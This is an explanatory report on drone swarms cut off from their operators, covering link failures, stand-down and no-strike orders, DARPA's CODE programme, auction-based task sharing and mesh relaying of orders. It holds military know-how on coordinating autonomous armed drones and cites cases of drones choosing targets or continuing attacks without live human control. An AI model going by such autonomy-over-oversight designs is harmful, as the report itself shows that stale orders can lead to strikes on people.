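# Drone swarms cut off from their operators: how they cooperate and how new orders reach them

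## Why swarms lose contact and what kinds of order must still reach them

A drone swarm is a group of drones that divide work among themselves under one operator or team. The operator sets a task, such as searching an area, and the drones agree by radio which of them flies where. Armed forces want swarms because a few people can direct many cheap aircraft, and the group can carry on after losing some drones. Kinsler, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Agent swarms*, put the size of flying swarms of practical interest at roughly 10 to 100 drones.

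Drones form a swarm only if they coordinate with each other. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) excludes attacks in which many drones arrive together without coordinating, and suggests the term "proto-swarms" for them. Much of what flies in current wars fits that description. Late in 2026, a specialist in Ukraine's military intelligence, interviewed for The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, still described drones that coordinate their attacks in the air as a worry for the future. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Most of the evidence on lost contact therefore comes from single drones, loose groups and, in one important case, a crewed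 aircraft.

### How an operator commands a drone

A drone and its operator communicate over a radio connection called the data link. The operator sends commands for steering the drone and using its payload, and the drone sends back camera pictures, flight data and the state of the payload. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a university textbook chapter, says the link can also supply the drone's distance and direction from the ground station, which helps with navigation. An operator who loses the link may therefore lose the ability to give orders, the view of what the drone is doing, and one way of locating it.

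How much a lost link matters depends on the style of command. A pilot who steers by video needs the link constantly, while an operator who marks a destination on a map needs it for only a second or two, and the drone may then fly for half an hour on that one instruction. Ukraine already works this way with groups of cargo drones. In the system that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area, software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Verbruggen might well call this a proto-swarm too, since central software does the planning, but swarms need the same division of labour between person and machine.

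Verbruggen listed four ways to control a true swarm. The operator can switch the group between pre-programmed behaviours, change a setting such as the spacing between drones, steer one drone that the others follow, or place virtual markers that attract or repel them. She expected the first, a "playbook" of ready-made tactics, to be the most common in battle. A playbook suits poor radio conditions because choosing a tactic takes only a short message. But the designers write the plays before launch, so an order to stop attacking works only if they included a play for it.

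### Why the link fails

*Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, a 2025 conference concept paper by the American and British defence researchers Chan, Santry and Hawkins, attributes broken military links to the adversary, the environment and technical faults. It also distinguishes breaks that a unit plans from unexpected ones. Drones routinely lose contact because of jamming, terrain, distance or deliberate radio silence.

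Jamming means transmitting on the frequencies that a link uses, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Depending on their programming, some jammed drones fly on and others turn back towards the last place where they had a signal. To avoid jamming, armies are buying more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. However, the cable joins one drone to one operator and does not carry messages between drones. Russia has relied on mesh networks, which are radio networks in which every member can pass on messages for the others. A commercial supplier can also cut a link. Hindustan Times reported that Russia began using mesh networks in 2025 and relied on them more after February 2026, when SpaceX cut off the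 Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation.

Many drone radios need a more or less clear line between the two antennas, so a ridge or a tall building is enough to break the link. A drone that flies low to avoid detection has more of these obstacles in the way.

Distance limits radio contact even for large aircraft with good radios. Crews use line-of-sight radio for take-off and landing of the American Predator and Reaper. It reaches about 170 miles, according to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, and control from further away goes through satellites. Small drones have a much shorter range. Verbruggen noted that the low cost that makes swarms attractive also means poorer communications equipment, because better radios add weight and cost.

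Deliberate silence is the odd one out, since the unit chooses it. A transmission can give away a drone's position. Kinsler and colleagues described the resulting dilemma: a drone gains nothing for itself by sending a message and takes on risk, so each would do best to keep quiet and listen, but if all of them do so the swarm can no longer act together. Their model puts a number on how much silence a pair of drones can afford. Let $p$, between 0 and 1, be how accurately each drone can aim a message at the other, based on the last position report it received. For two identical drones with no chance of finding each other by luck, their equation reduces to

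$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\gamma p + \alpha L\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which old position reports go stale, $\alpha$ is how often each drone transmits and $L$ is the share of transmissions that the surroundings let through. The first term is forgetting and the second is fresh news. The two balance at $p = 1 - \gamma/(\alpha L)$. If news gets through at four times the rate at which it goes stale, aim settles at 0.75. If it gets through no faster than it goes stale, aim falls to zero and the pair lose each other entirely. So there is a floor below which silence does not merely thin out contact but ends it. The model assumes narrow transmissions that a drone must point at the receiver, and the researchers tested it only in simulation; a drone that broadcasts in all directions has no aim to lose, though it is easier to detect.

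A break in contact can be hard to notice. Chan and colleagues observed that soldiers often do not realise that their radios are affected. For a drone, a quiet channel could mean that the commander has nothing new to order or that the order never arrived, and it cannot tell which unless the operator transmits on a known schedule. Kinsler and colleagues found that overly long round-trip times were a useful sign of a bad link, and proposed that a drone stop sending to partners that show this sign. This reduces risk, but a drone cut off this way also misses whatever its partners would have passed on.

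### Full connection, partial connection and islands

An operator might have five drones, A to E, over a valley. At first there is full connection, meaning that the operator and the drones are all within range of one another and the operator's order reaches every drone in a single transmission.

The drones then spread out, and a ridge separates A and B, on the operator's side, from D and E. Drone C, above the gap, can still exchange messages with both groups. The swarm now has partial connection, so an order for D has to go through C. Kinsler and colleagues used the smallest version of this case, in which two of three drones cannot reach each other but can both reach the third. Messages between those two get through only if the third drone is in place and its software forwards what it receives. Links can also differ by direction. If D receives C's messages but C receives nothing back, an order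 can reach D, but its acknowledgement, the message reporting that it arrived, cannot reach C.

Now C runs low on battery and lands. D and E can still reach each other, but not the operator or the rest of the swarm. They form an island, and each is in lost link, meaning it has no working connection to its operator, direct or relayed. A single drone out of everyone's range is also an island.

D and E can still divide the search area, warn each other of obstacles and, if their instructions allow it, attack. If the operator now cancels the attack, A and B receive the message but D and E do not, and they cannot learn of it from each other. Islands also merge and split as drones move. Chan and colleagues pointed out that after a break the two sides of a network may hold conflicting data, that timestamps are needed to put it in order, and that the most important data should go first in case the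 link fails again. An armed swarm should therefore send attack cancellations before video.

### Permissions, restrictions and revocations

A cut-off drone may miss three kinds of order. A permission allows a drone to do something it otherwise may not do, such as strike a class of target in a given area. A restriction narrows what a drone may do. Examples are a stand-down order (an order to stop attacking, whether or not the drone must also return or land), a new no-strike area, and tighter rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when, where and against which targets force may be used. A revocation withdraws a permission or cryptographic key that the commander issued earlier. A cryptographic key is secret data that drones use to check where a message came from.

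Revocations and restrictions overlap, but a restriction can also limit permissions that haven't been issued yet. Cancelling permission 12 has no effect on a drone that also holds permission 13, whereas "No strikes east of the river" applies to both permissions and any issued later.

When permission to strike arrives late, the drone circles while the target drives away, and the commander tries again. The delay can be serious if troops under fire are waiting for the strike. Still, the error is a failure to act, which the commander can often correct later.

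If a restriction arrives late, an aircraft may attack a target it should have spared. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on the trauma centre that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for another several hundred metres away. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off without the list, 69 minutes early, to respond to an emergency, according to the American commander in Afghanistan in Campbell (2015), *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*. In flight its electronics failed, so it could not transmit video or exchange electronic messages. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the list but did not notice the match.

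Firing began at 2:08 in the morning. MSF's call reached an officer at headquarters at 2:20, but the command did not grasp the mistake until 2:37. Campbell said the aircraft had already stopped firing by then. *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, by CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, instead reports that warnings began at about 2:19, passed through several levels of command, and led the ground commander to halt the strike at about 2:38. In both accounts, more than half of the firing came after the first warning. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the figure at 42.

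Radio failure explains only part of this. The crew could still report its target to headquarters, and Campbell named human error as the main cause, with the lost electronic links as a contributing failure. Lost minutes matter for drones too. A swarm faces the same human delays at headquarters, plus the time an order needs to cross the gaps between disconnected groups of drones.

The harm from a late revocation depends on what it withdraws. If it cancels a permission to strike, the harm is the same as from a late restriction. If it cancels a key, the harm can spread to other drones. Until the revocation reaches them, whoever holds a captured drone's key may be able to send them orders they will accept.

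A government may also order a halt when drones are already on their way. In March 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered a pause in strikes on Ukrainian energy facilities. Russia's defence ministry then claimed that seven Russian drones had already been flying towards such targets and that Russian forces had shot them down. Fornusek, in *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire*, reported that The Kyiv Independent could not verify this, and Ukraine said that Russia had launched as many as 145 attack and decoy drones as well as missiles. If the Russian account is true, the order reached the air defences in time but either did not reach the drones or did not stop them.

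Verbruggen noted that a swarm takes a while to settle after a command, and that a command arriving at the wrong moment can backfire. Repeatedly ordering a partly broken-up swarm to regroup can scatter it further. An operator who gets no reply and keeps resending a formation order may therefore make matters worse. An order to hold fire should be safer to repeat because it does not ask the drones to rearrange themselves.

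### The 40-drone example

Some of these delays are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose that 40 drones are working over a square of 10 km by 10 km, and any two can exchange messages up to 2 km apart, but no farther. Each permission to strike lasts 15 minutes unless the commander renews it. At minute 0, a stand-down order reaches only one drone. These are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe a real system. The fixed 2 km limit is also a simplification, because real radio range varies with height, weather, obstacles and jamming.

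### The central difficulty

Chan and colleagues advised commanders to delegate authority before a planned break to the units that will be out of contact, so that they can advance the mission without having to ask. Software that lets drones cooperate without a live operator, as in the CODE programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, applies the same idea to machines. This is a sensible answer to jamming, but the drones act on the authority they had at last contact, so a swarm can continue its mission after its orders have changed.

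How serious a loss of contact is depends on how long a drone may act alone and how much it may decide. The Kyiv Independent reported that with some Russian Geran drones, a pilot selects the target on camera and onboard software completes the attack even if jamming cuts the link, so the drone acts alone only briefly. The Russian Shahed's usual program is more open-ended. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, a Shahed that loses remote guidance searches for a target until its fuel runs out. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), he said that Russia used a different program in an attack on 2 December 2026 that killed nine people. He said that because jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, the drones struck Kyiv more or less at random on their own guidance. This is one side's account,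 given within hours of the attack. If it is right, the defenders' jamming also kept Russia from calling the drones off.

In the most extreme case, drones never have a link to an operator. On 6 July 2026 about six drones with no antennas for reaching an operator flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One missed and hit an apartment building, and three people died. Hindustan Times, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that the drone's software had picked the target. No stand-down order could have reached the drone, however good the relaying, because it couldn't receive orders after launch.

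An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worried that a drone sent 200 km on its own might develop a system error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. A separate danger, to which a drone that works perfectly is just as exposed, is that its orders may change while it is out of contact. Verbruggen raised both problems for swarms, warning that operators have few chances to alter a swarm's behaviour after launch and citing researchers who doubt that an operator could always abort a mission that had turned dangerous.

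Having every drone stop attacking as soon as its link fails would make a missed stand-down order harmless, but it would also let an enemy disarm the swarm with a jammer, which the swarm's autonomy was meant to prevent.

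## How drones cooperate without their operator: DARPA's CODE programme and its successors

In 2015 DARPA set out to build the autonomy drones need to cooperate when cut off from their operators. The programme was called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). A "denied" environment is one where an enemy can block radio links and satellite navigation. Most American military drones then needed a pilot and a sensor operator working constantly over a communications link, supported by analysts. DARPA's summary page, *CODE*, describes software for existing aircraft that would let one person supervise a team of drones and would keep working when communications were poor or broken.

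### Phases and contractors

DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) set the goal of having one person command six or more aircraft. Jean-Charles Ledé, the programme manager, compared the teams to wolves, which hunt in packs with little communication. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) announced that, after a simulation phase, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon had won contracts to integrate the software, supported by six smaller firms from that phase. Lockheed's contract was worth $7.4 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two teams picked about 20 autonomous behaviours to develop.

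Both teams flew RQ-23 Tigershark drones at a Navy test range at China Lake, California, with CODE software controlling direction, altitude, speed and sensors. In January 2018 DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) named Raytheon as the company that would finish the software. Ledé said the flights had exceeded their objectives, which were to get the test infrastructure working. He claimed only promising progress on the cooperation itself. DARPA ended its part of the programme in 2019 and handed the software to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops and supports the US Navy's aircraft.

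### How a CODE team decides

Each aircraft in a CODE team keeps assessing its own condition and surroundings. The aircraft share what they find, negotiate who should do what, and recommend a team action to the human supervisor. In DARPA's 2015 description, the supervisor could approve the action, reject it or tell the team to collect more data. By 2016, rules that people set before the mission determined whether the software carried out a new plan directly or waited for approval.

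DARPA gave an example of how little the commander has to transmit. The commander circles a few drones on the screen, says "This is Group 1", circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area". The software forms the sub-team, divides the search among its members and gives their old tasks to the rest of the team, so an order to Group 1 also changes the duties of drones outside it. If one of those drones is out of contact, the task the software assigned to it may not get done.

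CODE stores its tactics as plays, much like the "playbook" control that Verbruggen expected to be most common in battle. Ledé, by then at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said this made it relatively easy to write new tactics for new missions.

CODE aircraft differ most from older drones when they lose contact with their operator. According to DARPA (2019), older drones then reverted to their last programmed mission. CODE aircraft instead "retained mission plan intent", in the words of DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). DARPA did not define the phrase, but its account of the tests suggests that the aircraft kept the commander's objectives on board and went on deciding among themselves how to meet them, even against targets not in the original plan.

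Because the older practice is rigid, a commander can work out roughly where an out-of-contact drone is and what it will do next. The commander of an out-of-contact CODE team knows its objectives but not which aircraft has gone where, or which new targets it has found. If the orders change before contact resumes, a CODE team may carry out an outdated task at a place the commander has never looked at, whereas a drone following the older practice does so at a place the commander chose.

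The supervisor also can't reject a plan once the link is lost. A team that needs approval then either does nothing or acts on the rules it took off with. DARPA reported that the test teams engaged simulated targets without live human direction, so they evidently did not wait for approval in those runs.

### The tests at Yuma

DARPA's two main demonstrations took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The series announced in November 2018 lasted three weeks and used up to six live aircraft and 24 simulated ones in the same mission. A human commander gave the team its objectives. The aircraft then had to navigate, search for targets and engage them. The targets were protected by a simulated air-defence system, and some appeared without warning while others were in the plan. DARPA said the team went without both communications and GPS for extended periods.

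In February 2019 six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, staff in a small operations centre switched on virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to see how the team coped. The Tigersharks were stand-ins with about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind.

DARPA called both demonstrations successful, but its accounts contain no measurements of how many targets the teams found, how long they went without contact or how often two aircraft chose the same target. Only six aircraft at a time were real. The rest were virtual, so they tested the software but not radios in flight.

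The slow aircraft also make it hard to judge how well a faster team would stay in radio contact. Two drones with a 2 km radio range that pass head-on, each flying at 30 metres per second, can exchange data for about 67 seconds. At ten times that speed, they have less than 7 seconds. DARPA said it scaled the simulated threats to suit the Tigersharks, but did not mention doing the same for radio range.

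Neither of DARPA's accounts mentions an attempt to recall or re-task a team that was already cut off. In the February runs, the staff changed the drones' surroundings and watched the team adapt. The runs, as described, did not test whether a stand-down order would have reached the team.

### What became of the software

NAVAIR set up a laboratory with a store of the tested algorithms and offered it to the other services. In October 2020 the drone maker General Atomics installed the software on an Avenger, a jet-powered drone. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020) describes the Avenger as a stand-in for Skyborg, an Air Force programme for autonomous aircraft. According to Ball's *DARPA CODE Autonomy Engine Demonstrated on Avenger UAS* (2020), the software manoeuvred the jet for over two hours without input from a pilot. The Avenger also coordinated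 with five virtual aircraft in an air-to-air search (ExecutiveBiz, *General Atomics Demos Autonomy Software in Avenger UAV Flight Test*, 2020). Earlier CODE tests had used slower stand-in aircraft and surface targets, but this test involved only one real aircraft.

CODE was still in use in 2022. ASDNews' *GA-ASI Flies Completely Autonomous UAS Flight Using Avenger* (2022) describes a flight in which it helped connect an infrared sensor to a reinforcement-learning agent, software that learns by trial and error. There is less evidence of its use after that. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Uses Autonomy to Close F2T2EA Engagement Chain* describes a flight in which a NAVAIR programme called ARCANE supplied a weaving manoeuvre for two cooperating aircraft, a real leader and a simulated follower. The manoeuvre ran on a government-owned "autonomy core", but it is unclear whether that core contains any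 of CODE.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

DARPA has published little about how CODE aircraft negotiate their assignments. Academic work is more open, and one of its standard methods is the consensus-based bundle algorithm. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) proposed it as a way for a fleet to hold an auction without an auctioneer. Each drone keeps a list, called its bundle, of the targets it has claimed. For every target, it also records the highest bid it has made or received and which drone made that bid, and it keeps timestamps that show how recent its information is.

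The drones alternate between bidding and comparing. To bid on a target, a drone works out how much the target would add to its own plan. If $S$ is the score of a flight path, the bid for target $j$ is

$$\text{bid}_j = \max_n \left[\,S(\text{path with } j \text{ at place } n) - S(\text{path})\,\right]$$

The drone tries each target at every place in its route and uses the best result as its bid. It can claim a target only if its bid beats the highest one on record. Of the targets it can claim, it takes the one that adds the most value, then recalculates its bids for the others with that target in the route. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can't beat any more bids.

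Next, the drones send their records to any others in range. A drone that finds a higher bid for one of its targets gives that target up. It also gives up every target it claimed afterwards, because it calculated those bids assuming the lost target was on its route. Then it bids again.

Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about scoring, the drones settle on a plan in which no two of them hold the same target. The main assumption is that taking on other work never makes a target more valuable to a drone. They also proved that, with accurate shared information, the plan's total score is at least half of the best possible. The drones need not agree about the state of the world to avoid such conflicts, since the auction settles them by comparing bids.

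The drones do need to hear from each other. The proof covers a changing network only if the links that open over some limited period together connect the whole fleet. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to drones that communicate at irregular times rather than in shared rounds, but messages must still get through eventually.

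### Two islands claim the same target

The valley example from the previous section shows what happens when messages do not get through for a while. Drone C, above the gap in the ridge, has to photograph a bridge and a radio tower. As its battery runs low, C tells the drones on both sides that it is giving up its tasks, and lands. A and B now form one island and D and E another, and both islands know that the two tasks are open. A photograph scores 100 points, minus one for each minute between C's landing and a drone's arrival at the site.

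The bridge is worth more than the tower to every drone, so each one claims the bridge first and then bids for the tower as a second stop, six minutes later.

| Drone | Reaches bridge at minute | Bid for bridge | Reaches tower at minute | Bid for tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 16 | 84 |
| B | 3 | 97 | 9 | 91 |
| D | 5 | 95 | 11 | 89 |
| E | 12 | 88 | 18 | 82 |

B outbids A for both targets, and D outbids E for both. Each island's plan has no internal conflicts, but B and D are both flying to the bridge.

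At minute 2, B and D come within radio range of each other and compare records. B's bid of 97 for the bridge beats D's 95, so D gives up the bridge. D also gives up the tower, because it had based its bid of 89 on a detour over the bridge. It can now fly straight to the tower in about six minutes and arrive at about minute 8, so it bids 92. This beats B's 91, and B gives up the tower in the next exchange. After two exchanges, each drone has one target. D arrives about a minute later than it could have, since flying to the tower from the start would have got it there at minute 7.

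The auction can undo a double claim only before the drones act on it. If contact had returned at minute 6, both drones would already have photographed the bridge, which would have wasted some fuel. If the task had been a strike, the second drone would have attacked a place that the first had already hit, perhaps after people had come to help.

The auction handles a cancelled target worse than one claimed twice. Suppose the operator cancels the tower at minute 1, and only A and B hear the order and delete the tower from their lists. When D comes back into range, it still lists the tower with a bid of 89. A and B have no bid on record, and under the ordinary comparison rules any bid beats no bid, so they put the tower back on their lists. The auction has no place to record an order, so to keep the tower off their lists, A and B would have to store the cancellation and pass it to D.

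### Replanning between islands

Some newer methods store a record of this kind. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers drones that deliver medicine and food after a disaster and whose radios reach only 250 m. At that range a swarm spends most of its time split into isolated groups, often of a single drone, and may never have the connections that the older proofs assume. Each drone therefore flies its own plan without waiting for the swarm to agree, and revises it when a neighbour appears or leaves, when it finishes a task, and at a regular check of deadlines.

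To prevent double claims without any messages, the method gives each drone a loose home territory. It multiplies the cost of taking on a task by

$$\mu = 1 + \lambda\,\bar d^{\,\gamma}$$

where $\bar d$ is the distance from the drone's starting point to the task as a fraction of the map's diagonal, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how steeply the penalty rises. Distant tasks look expensive, so drones mostly leave them to whoever started nearby. The penalty disappears if a task is close to its deadline and nobody seems to have it. A lock also protects a drone that is serving a task or is on its final approach, for instance within 50 m, so that a slightly better bid cannot pull it away.

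Every drone also keeps a list of completed tasks. When two drones meet, each adds the other's entries to its own list and drops those tasks from its plan. No drone ever deletes an entry. Learning that a task is complete breaks the lock on it, which a rival bid cannot do. An armed swarm could pass on cancellations in the same way, which would fix the problem of the returning tower, but reinstating a target would be awkward because entries are permanent.

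Liu and Zhang simulated 6 to 16 drones on a field of 10 km by 10 km, the same size as in the 40-drone example. In a typical run with 10 drones and 30 tasks, pairs of drones met only about 15 times, for a median of 12 seconds. When the drones planned only once, over the links available at the start, the bundle algorithm and a close relative completed about 60% of the tasks that the drones could have reached in time, compared with about 80% for CC-OPI. Rerunning the bundle algorithm in flight accounted for about 10 points of the difference, and CC-OPI's own additions for another 9. To achieve these gains, the drones sent more messages and flew some wasted distance.

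The simulation left out drone failures and battery limits. Every drone knew every task from the start, except in the runs where new tasks appeared during the mission, and then all the drones learned of them instantly. The results therefore show that islands can share out known work well, but not how long a new instruction takes to reach an island.

### Predicting absent teammates

A cut-off drone can also estimate the messages its teammates would have sent. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) trained three simulated drones to map an unknown area together. Each drone sends out a compressed summary of its map and of what it is doing, and keeps a memory of past messages. When it receives nothing from any teammate, a neural network uses that memory and the drone's own latest observations to produce a substitute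 message, which the drone uses to steer. It never adds the substitute to its map, so a wrong estimate may send it the wrong way but can't add a nonexistent building to the map.

With each link failing at random 30% of the time, the drones covered 90.98% of the area, against 92.40% when every link worked. That gap is smaller than the variation between the ten runs. Without the predictor, coverage fell to 70.30%, and collisions rose from about 9 to about 55. Coverage was lower than with no links at all (83.44%) because the drones treated blank messages as information. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept. Random failures are also less severe than links blocked by a ridge. If they were the only cause of lost links, a drone would lose both teammates at once in about 9% of time steps, whereas an island of drones can go without contact for as long as terrain or jamming blocks its links.

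Predicting teammates' messages can hide a change of orders from a drone. The network learns what teammates usually send, and nothing in a drone's memory would let it predict a stand-down order that a commander has only just decided on. If B and D are out of contact when the operator calls off the search, D's predictor will keep producing messages as if B were still searching. If D relies on those messages, it may keep coordinating its search with a team that has already stopped.

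### Commander's intent for machines

When soldiers lose touch with headquarters, their leader is supposed to act on the commander's intent, a short statement of the result the commander wants and the key tasks needed to achieve it. Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argued for giving drones a version of this. He would load the key tasks before launch, because they are the easiest part of intent to turn into instructions for a machine.

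In Corbett's reconnaissance example, a unit launches drones to find enemy equipment on a list ranked by importance, and jamming soon cuts them off. The drones revert to their key tasks and visit the target areas in order, navigating without GPS if necessary. When a drone recognises something on the list, it estimates the position. It then flies back towards where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it reconnects. It reports the position and receives new tasks, with the intent either unchanged or updated.

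A stand-down order fits easily into this plan because the drone must regain contact to deliver its report, and people decide whether to fire only after that. This safeguard depends on the mission, since a drone whose key task was to destroy the target would have no reason to regain contact first. Corbett noted that the drone in his example did not need to use lethal force. He left cases where it would to existing American policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. He also acknowledged that no single American military drone yet has all the abilities his example needs.

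Another weakness is that key tasks are the least flexible part of commander's intent. A lieutenant who knows why the commander wants a bridge destroyed may hold off after seeing that friendly troops have already crossed it. A drone that stores the task "destroy the bridge" without the reason for it cannot decide to hold off in the same way. The more designers reduce intent to a list of tasks, the closer they come to the last programmed mission that CODE was meant to replace.

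In *Designing for Doctrine*, Thomas Enloe, a US Air Force engineer, warned against swarms in which every drone depends on a constant flow of data from the others or from a central computer, as in a light show. He preferred drones that can each navigate alone and that follow simple flocking rules: avoid collisions, match speed and stay near the others. Such a group can take a general order and keep going after it loses members or communications. Enloe still wanted an operator to be able to re-route the swarm in flight, but the flocking rules do not help a new order reach a drone that is out of range.

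### What current programmes disclose

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has announced that the British Army completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. Two industry groups, one led by Saab's subsidiary BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, supplied competing versions. The trials took place in realistic field conditions, with tasks such as reconnaissance in mind. Dstl said the drones were under "collective control", so the operator commands the group rather than each aircraft, but did not explain what the group does when it loses contact with the operator.

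American programmes disclose little more. The Pentagon now wants to buy autonomy software separately from aircraft, and Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a standard interface that should let the services move software between aircraft in hours instead of months. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise* (2026) reports that the company and the Air Force flew an Avenger with a government "starter kit" for such software in February 2026. If any current American swarm programme has published its rule for what drones do when they lose their link, it is not easy to find. The programmes may be keeping these rules secret because an enemy who knows what a drone does when jammed can plan for it. Without the rules, outsiders cannot check whether software still follows the same one after it moves to another aircraft.

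The British Army plans more experiments with its swarm in 2026 and 2027. Eight drones would be enough for a test missing from DARPA's accounts of CODE, in which testers split the swarm, change the orders on one side, and time how long the last drone on the other side takes to comply.

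## Relaying an order from drone to drone

A stand-down order can reach a drone beyond the operator's range within seconds if other drones form an unbroken path to it at that moment. In the valley example, C provided such a path to D and E until it landed. Without such a path, a drone has to store the order until it meets another drone. This is slower, and the meeting may never happen.

### How a mesh forms

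Drones in a mesh network find each other by broadcasting short "Hello" messages at regular intervals. A drone that receives a Hello adds the sender to its list of neighbours and includes that list in its own Hellos. If drone D receives a Hello from drone C that lists D, the link between them works in both directions.

When a drone stops receiving Hellos from a neighbour, it waits before removing that neighbour, because any single message can get lost. Under OLSR, a routing protocol published in 2003, a drone by default sends a Hello every two seconds and drops a neighbour after six seconds without one. Two drones flying apart at 30 metres per second each would open up another 360 m in that time, and the network would still be sending messages across the gap. *Speed-Aware Routing for UAV Ad-Hoc Networks* (2013) set the interval to half a second when comparing OLSR with a predictive version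 meant for fast-moving drones. With the same rule of three missed intervals, the extra distance would be 90 m, but the drones would send four times as many Hellos.

To send a message further than one neighbour, the network can route it or flood it. Routing means choosing one path to one destination. In a link-state protocol such as OLSR, every drone shares its neighbour list with the whole network, so each drone can build the same map of links and work out the best next drone to send a message to. McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, used a lightweight method of this kind to carry live video across several drones. Their software also uses measured network performance to pick the next drone.

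Flooding relays an order without a map of the network. Every drone that receives a new order transmits it once and ignores any further copies. Each order needs an identifying number so that drones can recognize copies, or they would repeat it to each other forever.

Routing is better for video or for an order that concerns one drone, but flooding takes far fewer transmissions when an order concerns every drone, as a stand-down order does. In the 40-drone example, a flood takes at most 40 transmissions. Sending a separate copy to each of the other 39 drones would take about 120, since the average distance between two points in the square is a little over 5 km, or three hops of 2 km. Flooding also keeps working when the map of links is out of date, and it gives most drones several chances to receive the order. If a drone has five neighbours that each transmit one copy, and each copy has an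 independent one-in-five chance of being lost, the drone misses all five about once in 3,000 times.

However, the copies are not fully independent, because the drones that receive a broadcast all try to repeat it at the same moment and their transmissions can collide. Designers reduce collisions by adding a short random delay or letting only some neighbours repeat the message. Radios also do not usually acknowledge broadcasts, so a drone cannot tell which neighbours missed one. The simplest remedy is to send a short order several times. Some protocols, such as VarDis, do this by attaching small updates to the regular Hellos.

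### How many neighbours a mesh needs

Flooding reaches only the drones that have some path to the source. Edgar Gilbert, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proposed a simple model of this problem in 1961. He placed radio stations at random on a plane and linked every pair within a fixed range. For $N$ drones with radio range $r$ over an area $A$, the average number of neighbours is

$$\bar n = \frac{N \pi r^2}{A}$$

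For 40 drones over 100 km², that gives 5.0 neighbours at a range of 2 km and 1.3 at a range of 1 km.

In very large random layouts, one connected group includes a large share of the drones if each drone has more than about 4.5 others in range on average; below that threshold, the network splits into many separate groups. The example swarm at 2 km is only just above the threshold. It would fall below if it lost five drones, or if jamming or bad weather cut the range to less than about 1.9 km.

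The threshold is exact only for an unlimited area, and many of the 40 drones in a 10 km square are near an edge. At a radio range of 2 km, a drone in a corner has only a quarter of its radio circle inside the square, so it has about one neighbour on average, compared with five for a drone in the middle. The average over the whole square is about 4.1, and on average about one drone in the 40 has no neighbour. With so few drones, the change from a split swarm to a connected one is not sharp, and one random layout may connect nearly all of them while another splits the swarm in half. The outcome is clearer at 1 km, where about 13 of the 40 drones would have no neighbour and an order that reaches one drone would probably reach only a few others.

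Real swarms can fly in a regular grid instead of at random. In a grid, 40 drones would be about 1.6 km apart, so at a range of 2 km every drone could reach its nearest neighbours and the whole swarm would be connected. But if the range fell below 1.6 km, every drone would lose all its neighbours at once, whereas a random layout would still contain some connected groups.

### Getting an order across several hops

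A path can exist and still lose the order. Suppose that each hop loses a message with probability $q$, and that each drone on the path sends it up to $t$ times until the next one confirms it. The chance that the order crosses $k$ hops is

$$P = (1 - q^t)^k$$

At 2 km per hop, an order needs at least four hops to travel from the centre of the 10 km square to a corner, and at least eight to travel between opposite corners.

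| Loss per hop | 4 hops, one try | 4 hops, up to three tries | 8 hops, one try | 8 hops, up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 99.6% | 43% | 99% |
| 20% | 41% | 97% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 6% | 59% | 0.4% | 34% |

An order is more likely to arrive if each drone along the path can repeat it than if only the operator's radio can, because each repeat from the operator must cross the whole path again. With a 20% loss per hop, three attempts by the operator over four hops succeed 79% of the time, against 97% with three attempts at each hop. An acknowledgement must travel back along the same path and can also get lost.

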